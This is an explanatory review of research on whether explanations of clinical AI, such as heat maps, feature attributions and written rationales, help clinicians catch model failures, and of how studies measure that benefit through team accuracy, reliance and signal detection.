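# Do explanations of clinical AI help clinicians detect model failure and make better decisions?

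## What are explanations of clinical AI, and how could they reveal a failure?

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient from data, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, how likely an intensive care patient is to have a cardiac arrest in the next few minutes, or how urgently someone arriving in the emergency department needs a doctor. Many recent systems are deep neural networks, with millions of numerical weights that clinicians cannot interpret as reasons for an output. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which here means anything shown with a model's output to account for it. Examples are a coloured overlay on the image, a ranked list of laboratory values, a set of similar patients or a paragraph of text.

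Supporters of explanations hope that clinicians will notice when the model is wrong, especially on patients unlike those it was trained on, and that clinician and model together will decide more accurately. Explanations could achieve one without the other. A clinician might catch more of the model's errors but become less accurate overall by also rejecting good advice. Accuracy might also rise without clinicians noticing more errors, because explanations make them more likely to follow a model that is more accurate than they are.

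The post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, by a researcher on the project, describes neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. The networks also learned to recognise, with near-perfect accuracy, which system an image came from. This improved their predictions because pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, but the improvement did not carry over to a new hospital system.

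Suppose a hospital outside the project installs such a network. A man with a cough but clear lungs has an X-ray, and the screen wrongly shows "pneumonia, 96%" beside a heat map with one red patch. If the patch lies over the metal marker that the radiographer placed by his shoulder, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the output. She has no such reason if the patch lies over the base of the right lung, an ordinary place for pneumonia.

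### How clinical models fail

Any model makes isolated errors. A detector might miss ten of every 100 pneumonias even at the hospital that supplied its training data, and those ten patients may have nothing in common except faint signs. A systematic failure is a pattern of errors in one group of patients, at one site or with one make of scanner.

Systematic failures often follow a distribution shift, a difference between the patients, equipment or records a model was trained on and those it is now used on. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProstateNet, a collection of 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. Models that grade the aggressiveness of prostate cancer lost 0.05 of AUC on average when they were moved from one scanner manufacturer or protocol to another. (AUC, the area under the curve,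 is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a worse case, a sepsis model already in hospital use. It reached an AUC of only 0.63 on external validation, which means testing on data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Routine use had not revealed the model's decay, according to Sánchez. This is not very surprising, because a doctor on a ward sees one patient at a time, so a systematic failure looks like a series of unrelated mistakes.

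The pneumonia networks had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training favours any cue that reduces error on the training data, and the origin of an image was one such cue. The post suggests that the networks relied on shortcuts more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, probably because the signs of pneumonia are harder to detect. If so, shortcuts are most likely to form where the medical task is hard, which is also where clinicians most want help.

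Shortcuts also help explain high-confidence errors. Confidence is a score the model gives for how likely its output is to be correct, and it may not match how often the model is right. The score comes from the same computation as the output, so a cue that wrongly pushes the network towards "pneumonia" also raises the confidence. A hospital that hides low-confidence outputs will therefore fail to hide this error.

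### What appears on the screen

Some models need no separate explanation. For example, a clinician can follow a short decision tree from inputs to output. Borra and colleagues reserve the word "interpretable" for such models, which often lack the capacity needed for imaging data. For deep networks, developers use a second procedure to probe the trained model and produce an account of its output, usually called a post-hoc explanation.

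A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from a late layer of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse maps that each respond to some learned pattern. It calculates how strongly the output, such as a pneumonia score for an X-ray, depends on each map, adds the maps together weighted by those sensitivities, and stretches the sum over the X-ray. The radiologist learns where the influence came from, but not what the network responded to there. If the patch is over the heart, the network could have been responding to an enlarged heart, a pacemaker wire or the exposure of the film. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) discusses the critic Cynthia Rudin, who holds that such maps explain nothing beyond where the influence came from.

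Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the model's output up or down. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on all of them, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. If the model predicts a sepsis risk of 10% on average and 40% for this patient, SHAP might assign 18 of the 30 extra percentage points to lactate, 9 to heart rate and 3 to age. These scores describe how the model uses its inputs, so a high score for lactate does not imply that lowering it would lower the patient's risk. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn in *To explain or not to explain?* that clinicians may wrongly read such correlations as causes.

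Other explanations compare the patient with other patients. A similar-case display retrieves the nearest patients with the same predicted label, and a prototype is a typical example of a class. In illustrations from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a simulated tool called ChestAId correctly identifies pneumonia in a 63-year-old man's right upper lobe. One version supports this reading with features of his own X-ray, and the other with a prototype. Comparisons with other patients don't show how similarity was measured. Two patients may count as similar because of their disease, their age or the machine that imaged them.

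A counterfactual shows how a patient's data would have had to differ for the model's output to change, such as a lactate of 1.5 instead of 4. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses a version that picks the nearest real case with a different predicted label. Both versions locate the model's decision boundary near the patient but don't show whether it is in the right place.

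Language models can write a rationale in medical prose, including findings, guidelines and exceptions that an image overlay cannot express. But the rationale is also output from the same model, and it is not guaranteed to give the reasons that led to the answer.

That gap concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeats Rudin's argument that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Partial faithfulness may be good enough, but the clinician cannot see how faithful an explanation is. In a 2018 study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models.

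What clinicians say they want partly overlaps with this list. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive care and four emergency medicine clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers described an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whom the clinician had not suspected, or a high urgency score for a patient who looked generally well. The clinicians wanted to see the variables behind the output so that they could check them against their own judgement when they disagreed with the model. They also wanted to know how the patient's course over time had contributed, how certain the model was, and where it might fall short, for example because it lacked part of the history. They liked the idea of seeing similar patients when working out a diagnosis, but not under time pressure. Many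 worried about alarm fatigue, and the group suggested showing results only when the model was very certain, though this would still let confident errors through.

The ten clinicians interviewed were chosen for convenience, were already familiar with such tools, and answered questions about an imaginary system. Their answers show what clinicians ask for but cannot show what would help them. They wanted explanations largely to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which is different from catching the model's mistakes.

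### From a mismatch to an override

For the heat map to save the man with clear lungs from needless antibiotics, the radiologist has to compare the red patch with what she knows about pneumonia. She must notice that the patch is on a metal marker beside the shoulder, where the disease cannot show, and infer that something else raised the score. She then has to discount the output, read the lungs afresh and record them as clear. Distrusting a wrong output leads to the right decision only if the clinician's own reading is correct.

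All of this assumes that the heat map is faithful, meaning that it highlights what the network used. If the network used the marker but the method highlighted the lung, the radiologist is testing a reason that played no part in the output. A method that wrongly highlights the edge of the film will also make a sound output look suspect.

For an explanation to reveal failures, wrong outputs must also come with visibly wrong reasons more often than right outputs do. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe two ways this can fail. An output can be plausible but wrong, as when the highlighted patch sits on a real shadow in the lung that is an old scar. It can also be right for the wrong reason, as when the patient does have pneumonia but the network relied on the marker. In an invented example, the model is wrong for 10 patients in 100, and the heat map looks odd for 6 of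 those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. The radiologist then sees 24 odd maps, 18 of which belong to correct outputs. If she overrides all 24 outputs without looking further, she discards three right answers for each wrong one, and she still misses the four errors whose maps look normal.

Checking an explanation also has to take less work than doing the task without it. An experienced radiologist reads a plain chest film quickly. If she can judge the red patch on a heat map only by reading the film as carefully as she would have anyway, the heat map has saved her no work, although it may have drawn her attention to an area she would have skipped. An explanation that lists four abnormal values from a record of several hundred pages saves more work, because checking those values is much quicker than reading the whole record.

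### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue that, in general, an explanation helps a person decide with AI advice only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze in which the AI claims that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route may take an exhaustive search, but a person can follow the drawn line in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. A line that avoids the walls confirms the AI's claim, but a line that crosses one does not prove that no route exists.

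Even an inaccurate AI can help if people can reliably tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy, and an AI with 10% accuracy whose explanations always reveal whether its answer is correct. The person accepts the AI's answer for the 10% of images it gets right and classifies the rest alone, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Together they are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

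Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published experiments by task. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer (a traced path through a maze, a supporting passage for a factual question), and all five showed complementarity. Of the other 24 experiments, 21 showed no complementarity. In the remaining three, the AI's advice and confidence produced it without any explanation. The tally fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, after the results had been published. Only one of the 29 experiments was clinical, a study of sepsis treatment, and it did not show complementarity.

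Most medical predictions are much harder to verify from an explanation than the solution to the maze. Fok and Weld's medical example is a lung cancer model that highlights an artefact outside the lung on a CT scan. The explanation is useful because it exposes a bad reason for the prediction, but it doesn't settle whether the patient has cancer, so somebody still has to read the scan. When the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a patient dies within a month, no explanation can verify the prediction.

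The theory implies that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a rationale points to a hairline fracture in the wrist, the radiologist can look and see the fracture, whether or not the network used it. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. This concession is important for systematic failures, because a clinician needs a true account of what the model used in order to discover that it relies on hospital markers and to distrust it in later cases too.

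### What an ideal reader would gain

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation as a piece of information and work out what it is worth. Their setting has a state *s* (the disease is present or absent), an action *a* (a biopsy or none) and a utility *u(a, s)* for each combination. Before acting, the reader sees some signal *V*. The best average result that anyone could achieve with that signal is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ].

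In words: for each possible signal, find the probability of disease, choose the action with the highest expected utility, and then average over all the signals. Let *X* be the patient's data, *Ŷ* the model's output and *Z* the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a function of the data and the output, so a reader who has both, and who knows how the function behaves, could work out *Z* for herself. Seeing it leaves her probabilities where they were, and therefore

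R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

If the reader has all the data that the model has, the model's output adds nothing either, because R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

The proof assumes a reader who knows exactly how often each pattern of data goes with disease and who calculates without effort. No clinician fits that description, but the theorem still shows that a heat map adds no new evidence about the patient, so any gain from it must come from something else.

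An explanation may help by saving the reader effort. Guo and colleagues describe a reader who takes in only a blurred version of the data and can infer disease more easily from the explanation than from the raw image. An explanation may also help by teaching the reader about the model. Unlike the ideal agent, a radiologist with newly installed software doesn't already know where the model errs. A heatmap that highlights a marker on one film gives her evidence about the network that she can use when reading later films.

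Guo and colleagues estimated how much patient data could improve biopsy decisions, using X-rays and hospital records from the public MIMIC datasets. They gave a biopsy that finds disease a utility of 1, a needless biopsy 0 and no biopsy 0.5. An ideal agent that made full use of the patient data averaged about 0.12 more than one that treated every patient alike, a gain of roughly a quarter. LIME and SHAP scores without the X-ray gave a much smaller gain, and nearest-neighbour examples did somewhat better than those scores. Readers would still have to get most of the value from the X-ray itself. No clinician saw an explanation, so the figures estimate only how much decisions could improve.

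Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld about verifiability, arguing that it coincides with usefulness only where the explanation itself reveals the state. An explanation that verifies nothing, they say, can still help people make better use of what they alone know, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable. Hardly any clinical explanation verifies a diagnosis, so Fok and Weld's theory implies that very few can help. Guo and colleagues' account leaves room for indirect help, which only an experiment with real readers can detect.

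### Automation bias

Both arguments assume that readers weigh what they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is a reason to doubt this. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in mammography, in an experiment that Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from a purported AI system, some of which were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Five radiology societies point out in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when the suggestion was wrong.

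The 80% comes from readings with a correct hint, so the 60-point gap reflects both the benefit of correct hints and the harm of incorrect ones. Even so, when the hint was incorrect, these readers were wrong four times in five, although they had the images and some training in reading them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers looks better than the mammography finding, but the experiment had too few readers to rely on the difference.

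An explanation could reduce automation bias or increase it. Seeing a reason may prompt clinicians to check the advice, or it may persuade them that the advice is sound. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, and another by Vered and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias in some cases. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. An explanation that only makes people warier will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

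### The case against explaining individual outputs, and the reply

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam concluded in 2021 that clinicians should not rely on current explanation methods to judge an output for an individual patient. Hatherley and colleagues set out the critique in two parts. First, post-hoc explanations approximate the model's computation without reproducing it, so they are a poor guide to what the model did. Second, even a perfect explanation would not justify the output, because knowing how a model arrived at an output does not establish whether the output is true. For example, the patch over the base of the right lung could faithfully represent the model's computation even though the man does not have pneumonia.

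Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of her talks. Auditors have a statistical advantage because they can compare many cases. If heat maps looked odd for three-fifths of wrong outputs and one-fifth of right ones, they would be a weak guide to any one patient, but an auditor with a thousand maps from the same hospital would soon notice how many centre on a metal marker. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further and would replace post-hoc explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about its internals.

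Hatherley and colleagues, replying to critiques of this kind, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and that other people rely on those experts anyway. This comparison is not entirely fair to the critics, because a radiologist can question a colleague and knows something of the colleague's record, neither of which is possible with a heat map. Their argument that explanations can improve understanding is stronger. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, and a doctor who can do this has some basis for deciding how much to rely on the output.

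Their main evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists with heat maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than with the black-box system alone. Senoner and colleagues report that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. If that holds up, imperfect faithfulness is not a decisive objection, because the maps helped their users tell good outputs from bad ones. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations raise accuracy under some conditions, and they call for more research to identify those conditions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also answer the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

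## How is the benefit of an explanation measured?

Researchers have tested explanations in different ways, and many of the tests could not have shown that clinicians decide better with an explanation than without one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts such tests into three levels by whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one.

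### Three levels of evaluation

In a functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures an explanation's quality without testing it on people, using a stand-in that a computer can calculate. Examples are the number of inputs the explanation lists and the drop in the model's output when someone blanks out the highlighted patch. This supports claims about the explanation itself, for instance that one heat map is more faithful than another. It can also rule out one kind of benefit, because radiologists cannot use heat maps to tell right outputs from wrong ones if the maps look the same for both. If the maps differ, researchers still have to test whether radiologists notice. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation when experiments with people have already validated the property being measured, when the method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

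A human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation, or working out what would have to change for the output to change. Lay participants are cheap and easy to recruit, so researchers can test, for example, whether people under time pressure understand a short list of inputs better than a long one. The results generalize poorly to clinical error detection, which depends on medical knowledge. A lay participant does not know that pneumonia cannot show beside the shoulder, so they have no reason to distrust a heat map that highlights a marker there.

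In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a part of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses, and would judge the explanation by results such as whether the doctors identify errors better. They also want researchers to compare it with explanations people have written for the same task, which is a demanding baseline. Only this level of evaluation can support the claim that explanations help clinicians catch more of a model's errors or decide more accurately. But it includes vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or imaged cases outside real care, so even a good result may not carry over to a busy ward.

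Few evaluations test explanations with real users doing real tasks. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 20% of evaluations of explanations involved users and about 5% were application-grounded. For health care, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a review in which 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians as experts.

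### Ratings and decisions

Many studies that recruit clinicians ask them how much they trust the system, how satisfied they are with it or how useful they found the explanation. These ratings don't measure whether decisions improved. A radiologist who accepted a model's wrong diagnosis, and never learns the true one, may still rate its heat map as very useful. A higher trust rating isn't necessarily better either, because a good explanation would lower trust at a hospital where the model fails often.

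A survey of users' preferences can favor a kind of explanation that leaves them less accurate than another when the model is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays judged a model's suggested findings with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both kinds together. Participants ranked the written explanations highest and the heat maps lowest. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps.

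*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies of explanations in health care, found by searching five databases in May 2024. Understanding was measured most often, in 33 studies, followed by trust in about 30. Researchers usually measured understanding by asking participants whether they had understood. Only two studies used a questionnaire to test participants' understanding of how the model worked. Only 23 studies compared participants' answers with the truth, and not all of these isolate the effect of the explanation, because the review counts performance with the whole system, output and explanation together.

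The review lists only two studies of reliance, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classified measurements of how often people changed their answers after seeing the model's as "explanation power", the capacity of an explanation to make the user accept the output. An explanation scores well on that measure if it persuades the user, whether or not the output is right. The review also excluded 19 papers in which a person or a script stood in for the AI, so it misses some experiments that tested decisions. Even so, most of the studies it covers asked clinicians for their opinion of the explanation and did not check whether it improved their answers.

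### What to compare with what

Hekler and Buettner argue that researchers should stop comparing AI with physicians and instead ask whether physicians using AI outperform physicians working alone. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to install a system, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether to turn on the explanations.

Radiologists might diagnose pneumonia with 75% accuracy on their own and 84% when they see a model's output together with a heat map. The nine-point gain is the joint effect of the output and the heat map. If the output alone would have brought them to 82%, the heat map added two points, but if it would have brought them to 87%, the heat map lowered their accuracy by three. An experiment with only these two arms can't distinguish between these possibilities, however many radiologists take part. That requires a third group that sees the output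 without the heat map.

Guo and colleagues, who proved that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation, define the explanation's behavioural value as the average utility of people's decisions when they have the output and the explanation, minus the average when they have the output alone. People are randomly assigned to one condition or the other. The value can be negative. A study still needs an arm in which clinicians work alone, to show whether the model itself is useful.

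A fourth arm with a meaningless explanation may be worth including. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which lay participants saw an AI's verdict and judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the verdict alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the gain therefore seems to have had little to do with the information the highlights gave about the AI. A likely reason is that highlights of any kind made people follow the AI more often, which improved their accuracy because the AI was far better than they were at spotting fakes.

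A study arm can also include more than the explanation being tested. Kraft and colleagues had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The scorers worked under three conditions: by hand, with a black-box AI, and with a transparent version of the AI. When they used the AI to check their own finished work, the transparent version gave a median improvement of about 30% over the black box in finding individual arousals. But the transparent version combined feature attributions with displays of the model's confidence and decision threshold, so the attributions may account for only part of the improvement, or none of it. Kraft and colleagues also measured this improvement against the clinical standard on which they had trained the AI, and copying the AI more often would also have brought a scorer closer to that standard. To guard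 against this, they built a second standard from the consensus of several annotators.

### Team accuracy

The accuracy of clinician and model together depends on how often the model is right and on what the clinician does in either case:

t = m·a + (1 − m)·r.

Here *t* is team accuracy and *m* is the model's accuracy. The accuracy of the clinician's final answers is *a* when the model is right and *r* when it is wrong. In an invented example, an explanation makes clinicians reject both good and bad advice less often, which raises *a* from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers *r* from 0.50 to 0.40.

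| | Output alone | Output plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy when the model is right (*a*) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Final accuracy when the model is wrong (*r*) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Team accuracy where the model is 80% accurate | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Team accuracy at a new hospital where it is 60% accurate | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The explanation adds two points at the first hospital and subtracts one at the second, although clinicians respond to it identically in both. It breaks even when the gain on right outputs equals the loss on wrong ones: 0.05*m* = 0.10(1 − *m*), so *m* = 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. Below that accuracy, the explanation does harm. An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to follow the model will look good where the model works well and do harm where a distribution shift has made the model less accurate.

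The example assumes that *a* and *r* stay the same when the model moves to the second hospital, but either could change. Patients there may also be harder for the clinician to diagnose. The model's new errors may be stranger and so easier to catch, or clinicians may grow wary after seeing several of them. The formula therefore doesn't predict what will happen at the second hospital, but it does show that a study reporting only overall accuracy omits the figures needed for an estimate.

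It also shows how much the overall result depends on the model accuracy the experimenter chooses. Kayser and colleagues set their model's accuracy at 70%, so that participants would meet a reasonable number of errors without finding the model useless. With the invented figures above, the explanation would produce a loss of 2.5 points at 50% accuracy, a gain of half a point at 70%, and a gain of 3.5 points at 90%.

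When the question has only two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, *a* and *r* also measure reliance. The over-reliance rate is 1 − *r* and the under-reliance rate is 1 − *a*. This no longer holds with more possible answers, because a clinician can detect the model's failure and still get the diagnosis wrong. For example, a doctor may rightly reject "pneumonia" but diagnose heart failure in a patient who has a clot in the lung. A study of failure detection therefore has to record whether clinicians rejected the advice as well as whether their final answer was correct.

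### Where the wrong advice comes from

Estimating *r* requires wrong outputs, and the simplest source is a real model's mistakes. Kayser and colleagues trained a classifier on hospital X-rays, had three experienced radiologists annotate 160 of its cases, and selected 80 of them to get the proportion of errors they wanted. The classifier's wrong suggestions came with heat maps and texts produced by real explanation methods, as they would in practice. However, images that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. A low *r* may therefore reflect faint signs of disease as much as misplaced trust, and separating the two requires other clinicians to read the same images without the model's help.

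Planted errors avoid this problem. The researcher writes the advice, as in the mammography experiment on automation bias, where radiologists saw suggestions from a purported AI. Some readers can then see a film with correct advice while others see the same film with wrong advice, so the difficulty of the film cancels out. But a planted error has no explanation of its own, so the researcher has to invent one. If the researcher draws a red patch over the wrong lung, the experiment measures how clinicians respond to the researcher's idea of a bad heat map. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded simulated systems partly because real models and explanation methods have limitations that invented ones may lack.

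A third source is a deliberately biased model, like the ones Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians. Its errors most closely resemble the systematic failures that follow a distribution shift. The researcher knows which cue causes the errors and can check that the explanation shows it before testing whether clinicians notice. A crude bias may be easier to notice than the shortcuts models learn on their own, so a good result may overstate how much the explanation helps. But if clinicians miss even a crude bias, there is little reason to expect them to catch a subtle one.

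An explanation can be right or wrong independently of the model's output. Kayser and colleagues asked radiologists to rate, from 1 to 7, how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a text can describe the X-ray accurately without giving the actual reasons for the model's output. They then grouped cases by explanation rating and whether the output was correct. A wrong output with a poor explanation is "revealing", because the explanation may alert the reader to the error, while a wrong output with a good explanation is "misleading". A correct output is "convincing" if its explanation is good and "confusing" if it is poor.

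If an experimenter pairs every wrong output with an absurd explanation and every right output with a sensible one, explanations will seem excellent for detecting errors. Their value in practice depends on how often misleading and confusing explanations occur. Kayser and colleagues selected images so that all levels of explanation quality were well represented. This let them study each kind, but the proportions in their experiment differ from those a hospital would see.

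### Who sees what, and when

In a between-subject design, each clinician uses one version of the system, and the researcher compares groups. Clinicians differ a great deal in skill, so the groups have to be large. In a within-subject design, every clinician uses every version, and the researcher compares each clinician's results across versions. This needs far fewer people, but using one version can affect how a clinician responds to the next. For example, a radiologist who has just seen a model make absurd mistakes may distrust the next one. Kayser and colleagues used a within-subject design. To reduce this risk, they gave each participant the four versions in random order, enforced three-minute breaks and stressed that each version was a different AI model, although all four used the same image classifier.

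Random order is the most important of these precautions. Some experiments instead have every participant complete the same phases in the same order. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists worked first alone, then with the AI's output, and finally with explanations as well. By the last phase, participants have had more practice at the task and more experience with the model, and they may also be tired. An improvement from the second phase to the third could therefore come from the explanations or from the practice. Swapping the order for half the participants would help separate these effects, but increasing the sample size would not.

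The researcher must also decide whether clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Without a first answer, agreement is hard to interpret. A radiologist who had already decided on pneumonia did not rely on the model if its output was also pneumonia. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the reliance level as the probability that a person's final choice is the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's first answer.

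Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's may change the behaviour under study, because they may stick to an opinion they have recorded. The evidence is thin. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed, online participants estimated the risk that defendants would be re-arrested. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's recommendation straight away. Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers got closer to the correct number of arousals when they used the AI to check their finished work, but they were slower, and most preferred to have its help from the start. A hospital would have to weigh the same trade-off, so an experiment should use the order that the hospital plans to use.

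### Readers and cases

In the study by Kayser and colleagues, 85 participants each judged 80 images, giving 6,800 answers. These answers are not independent, because each participant's answers reflect her skill and caution, and the answers to each image reflect its difficulty. An analysis that ignores this will report far too narrow a margin of error. Kayser and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of the explanation and the advice while accounting for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between images.

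The number of cases matters most when measuring how participants respond to wrong advice. If the model is right on 70% of 80 images, only 24 images have a wrong suggestion, and each participant sees about six of them with each version of the system. One image with a plainly implausible heat map could produce dozens of correct rejections and raise *r* for heat maps in general. Adding readers would not help much, because they would all see the same 24 errors.

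Many studies also have few participants. In Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of the 21 acknowledged this as a limitation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small for meaningful conclusions and would prefer thorough interviews with the same few clinicians. Neither a null result nor a positive one from a study of that size should carry much weight.

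### Telling right advice from wrong

An explanation can change how well clinicians distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, or only how readily they follow any advice. For example, radiologists might follow 80% of a model's correct outputs and 40% of its incorrect ones without explanations, but 90% and 57% with them. They accept more of both, but the gap between the two rates narrows from 40 points to 33, so their judgement appears to have got worse.

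Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a different answer. It assumes that every output strikes the radiologist as more or less credible and that she follows those above some threshold. Right outputs are more credible on average, but the two sets overlap. If credibility follows a bell curve of the same width in both sets, the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is

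d′ = z(follow rate for right advice) − z(follow rate for wrong advice),

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the radiologist cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. Without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), and with them it is 1.28 − 0.18. Both come to about 1.1. The radiologists discriminate no better and no worse than before. They have lowered their threshold, and an instruction to trust the model more could have done the same.

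On a yes-or-no question, the lower threshold raises these radiologists' accuracy from 76% to about 81% if the model is 80% accurate, but reduces it from 72% to 71% if the model is 60% accurate. An experiment with a good model would therefore show that explanations raised accuracy, even though they had not helped anyone recognise errors.

A rise in *r* is weak evidence that explanations help clinicians detect failure, because greater wariness alone would raise *r* while lowering *a*. Better discrimination raises d′. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the question in the table above has two answers, d′ rises from 1.28 to 1.39 while the share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch falls from 50% to 40%. Clinicians in that example have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but much more willing to follow advice in general. Readers of such a study need both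 follow rates, since d′ alone would hide the additional missed errors. d′ also depends on the assumption about bell curves, which a study with a few dozen wrong outputs can hardly check.

### Complementarity

A clinician and a model show complementarity when together they are more accurate than either alone, which is a harder test than improvement over the clinician. In the running example, radiologists alone reach 75% accuracy and the first hospital's model alone reaches 80%. Together they reach 82% without explanations and 84% with them, so they show complementarity either way, and explanations only increase the margin. If radiologists at the second hospital also reach 75% alone, they would do better without the model, because with it they reach only 74%, or 73% when it gives explanations.

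Complementarity is possible only if the model provides information that the clinician lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of the AI's information as the value of decisions that use both sources minus the value of decisions that use the human's information alone. Making a model better at detecting findings that radiologists already see may raise its accuracy but adds little marginal value. Two sources can also be worth more together than separately, as in the paper's example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only above some level of certainty.

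In a hypothetical example, a disease affects 1% of patients, and a doctor and a model each detect 90% of cases and raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The probability of disease is about 15% after one alarm and about 77% after both, if their errors are independent. If doctors treat when the probability is above 50%, they would treat only after both alarms.

For chest X-rays, AI models and radiologists do seem to have complementary information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares five image models with radiologists' reports on the same films, from the MIMIC datasets. In every comparison, the model and the reports each contained information about the diagnosis that the other lacked. The calculation assumes that someone can combine the two perfectly, so it measures only the potential benefit of combining them.

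### How well could anyone have done?

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues object that people cannot know in advance whether advice is correct. If a model is right on nine out of ten similar X-rays and the radiologist has no better information, she should follow it, and that decision is still reasonable when the model turns out to be wrong.

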